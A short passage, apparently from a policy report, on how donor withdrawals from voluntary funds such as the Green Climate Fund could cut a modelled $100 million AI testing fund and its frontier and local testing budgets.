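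Voluntary funds are even more fragile. The Trump administration cancelled $4 billion that earlier administrations had promised to the Green Climate Fund, according to Climate Funds Update. In May 2026, Britain told the Fund that it would also reduce its pledge (Green Climate Fund, 2026). If a donor that had promised a quarter of a $100 million AI fund withdrew, each aim would lose $12.5 million in the model's basic case. That is about a fifth of the budget for frontier testing, but more than a third of the budget for local testing and adaptation. At $50,000 per tester, $12.5 million would pay for ten testers in each of 25 countries for a year.
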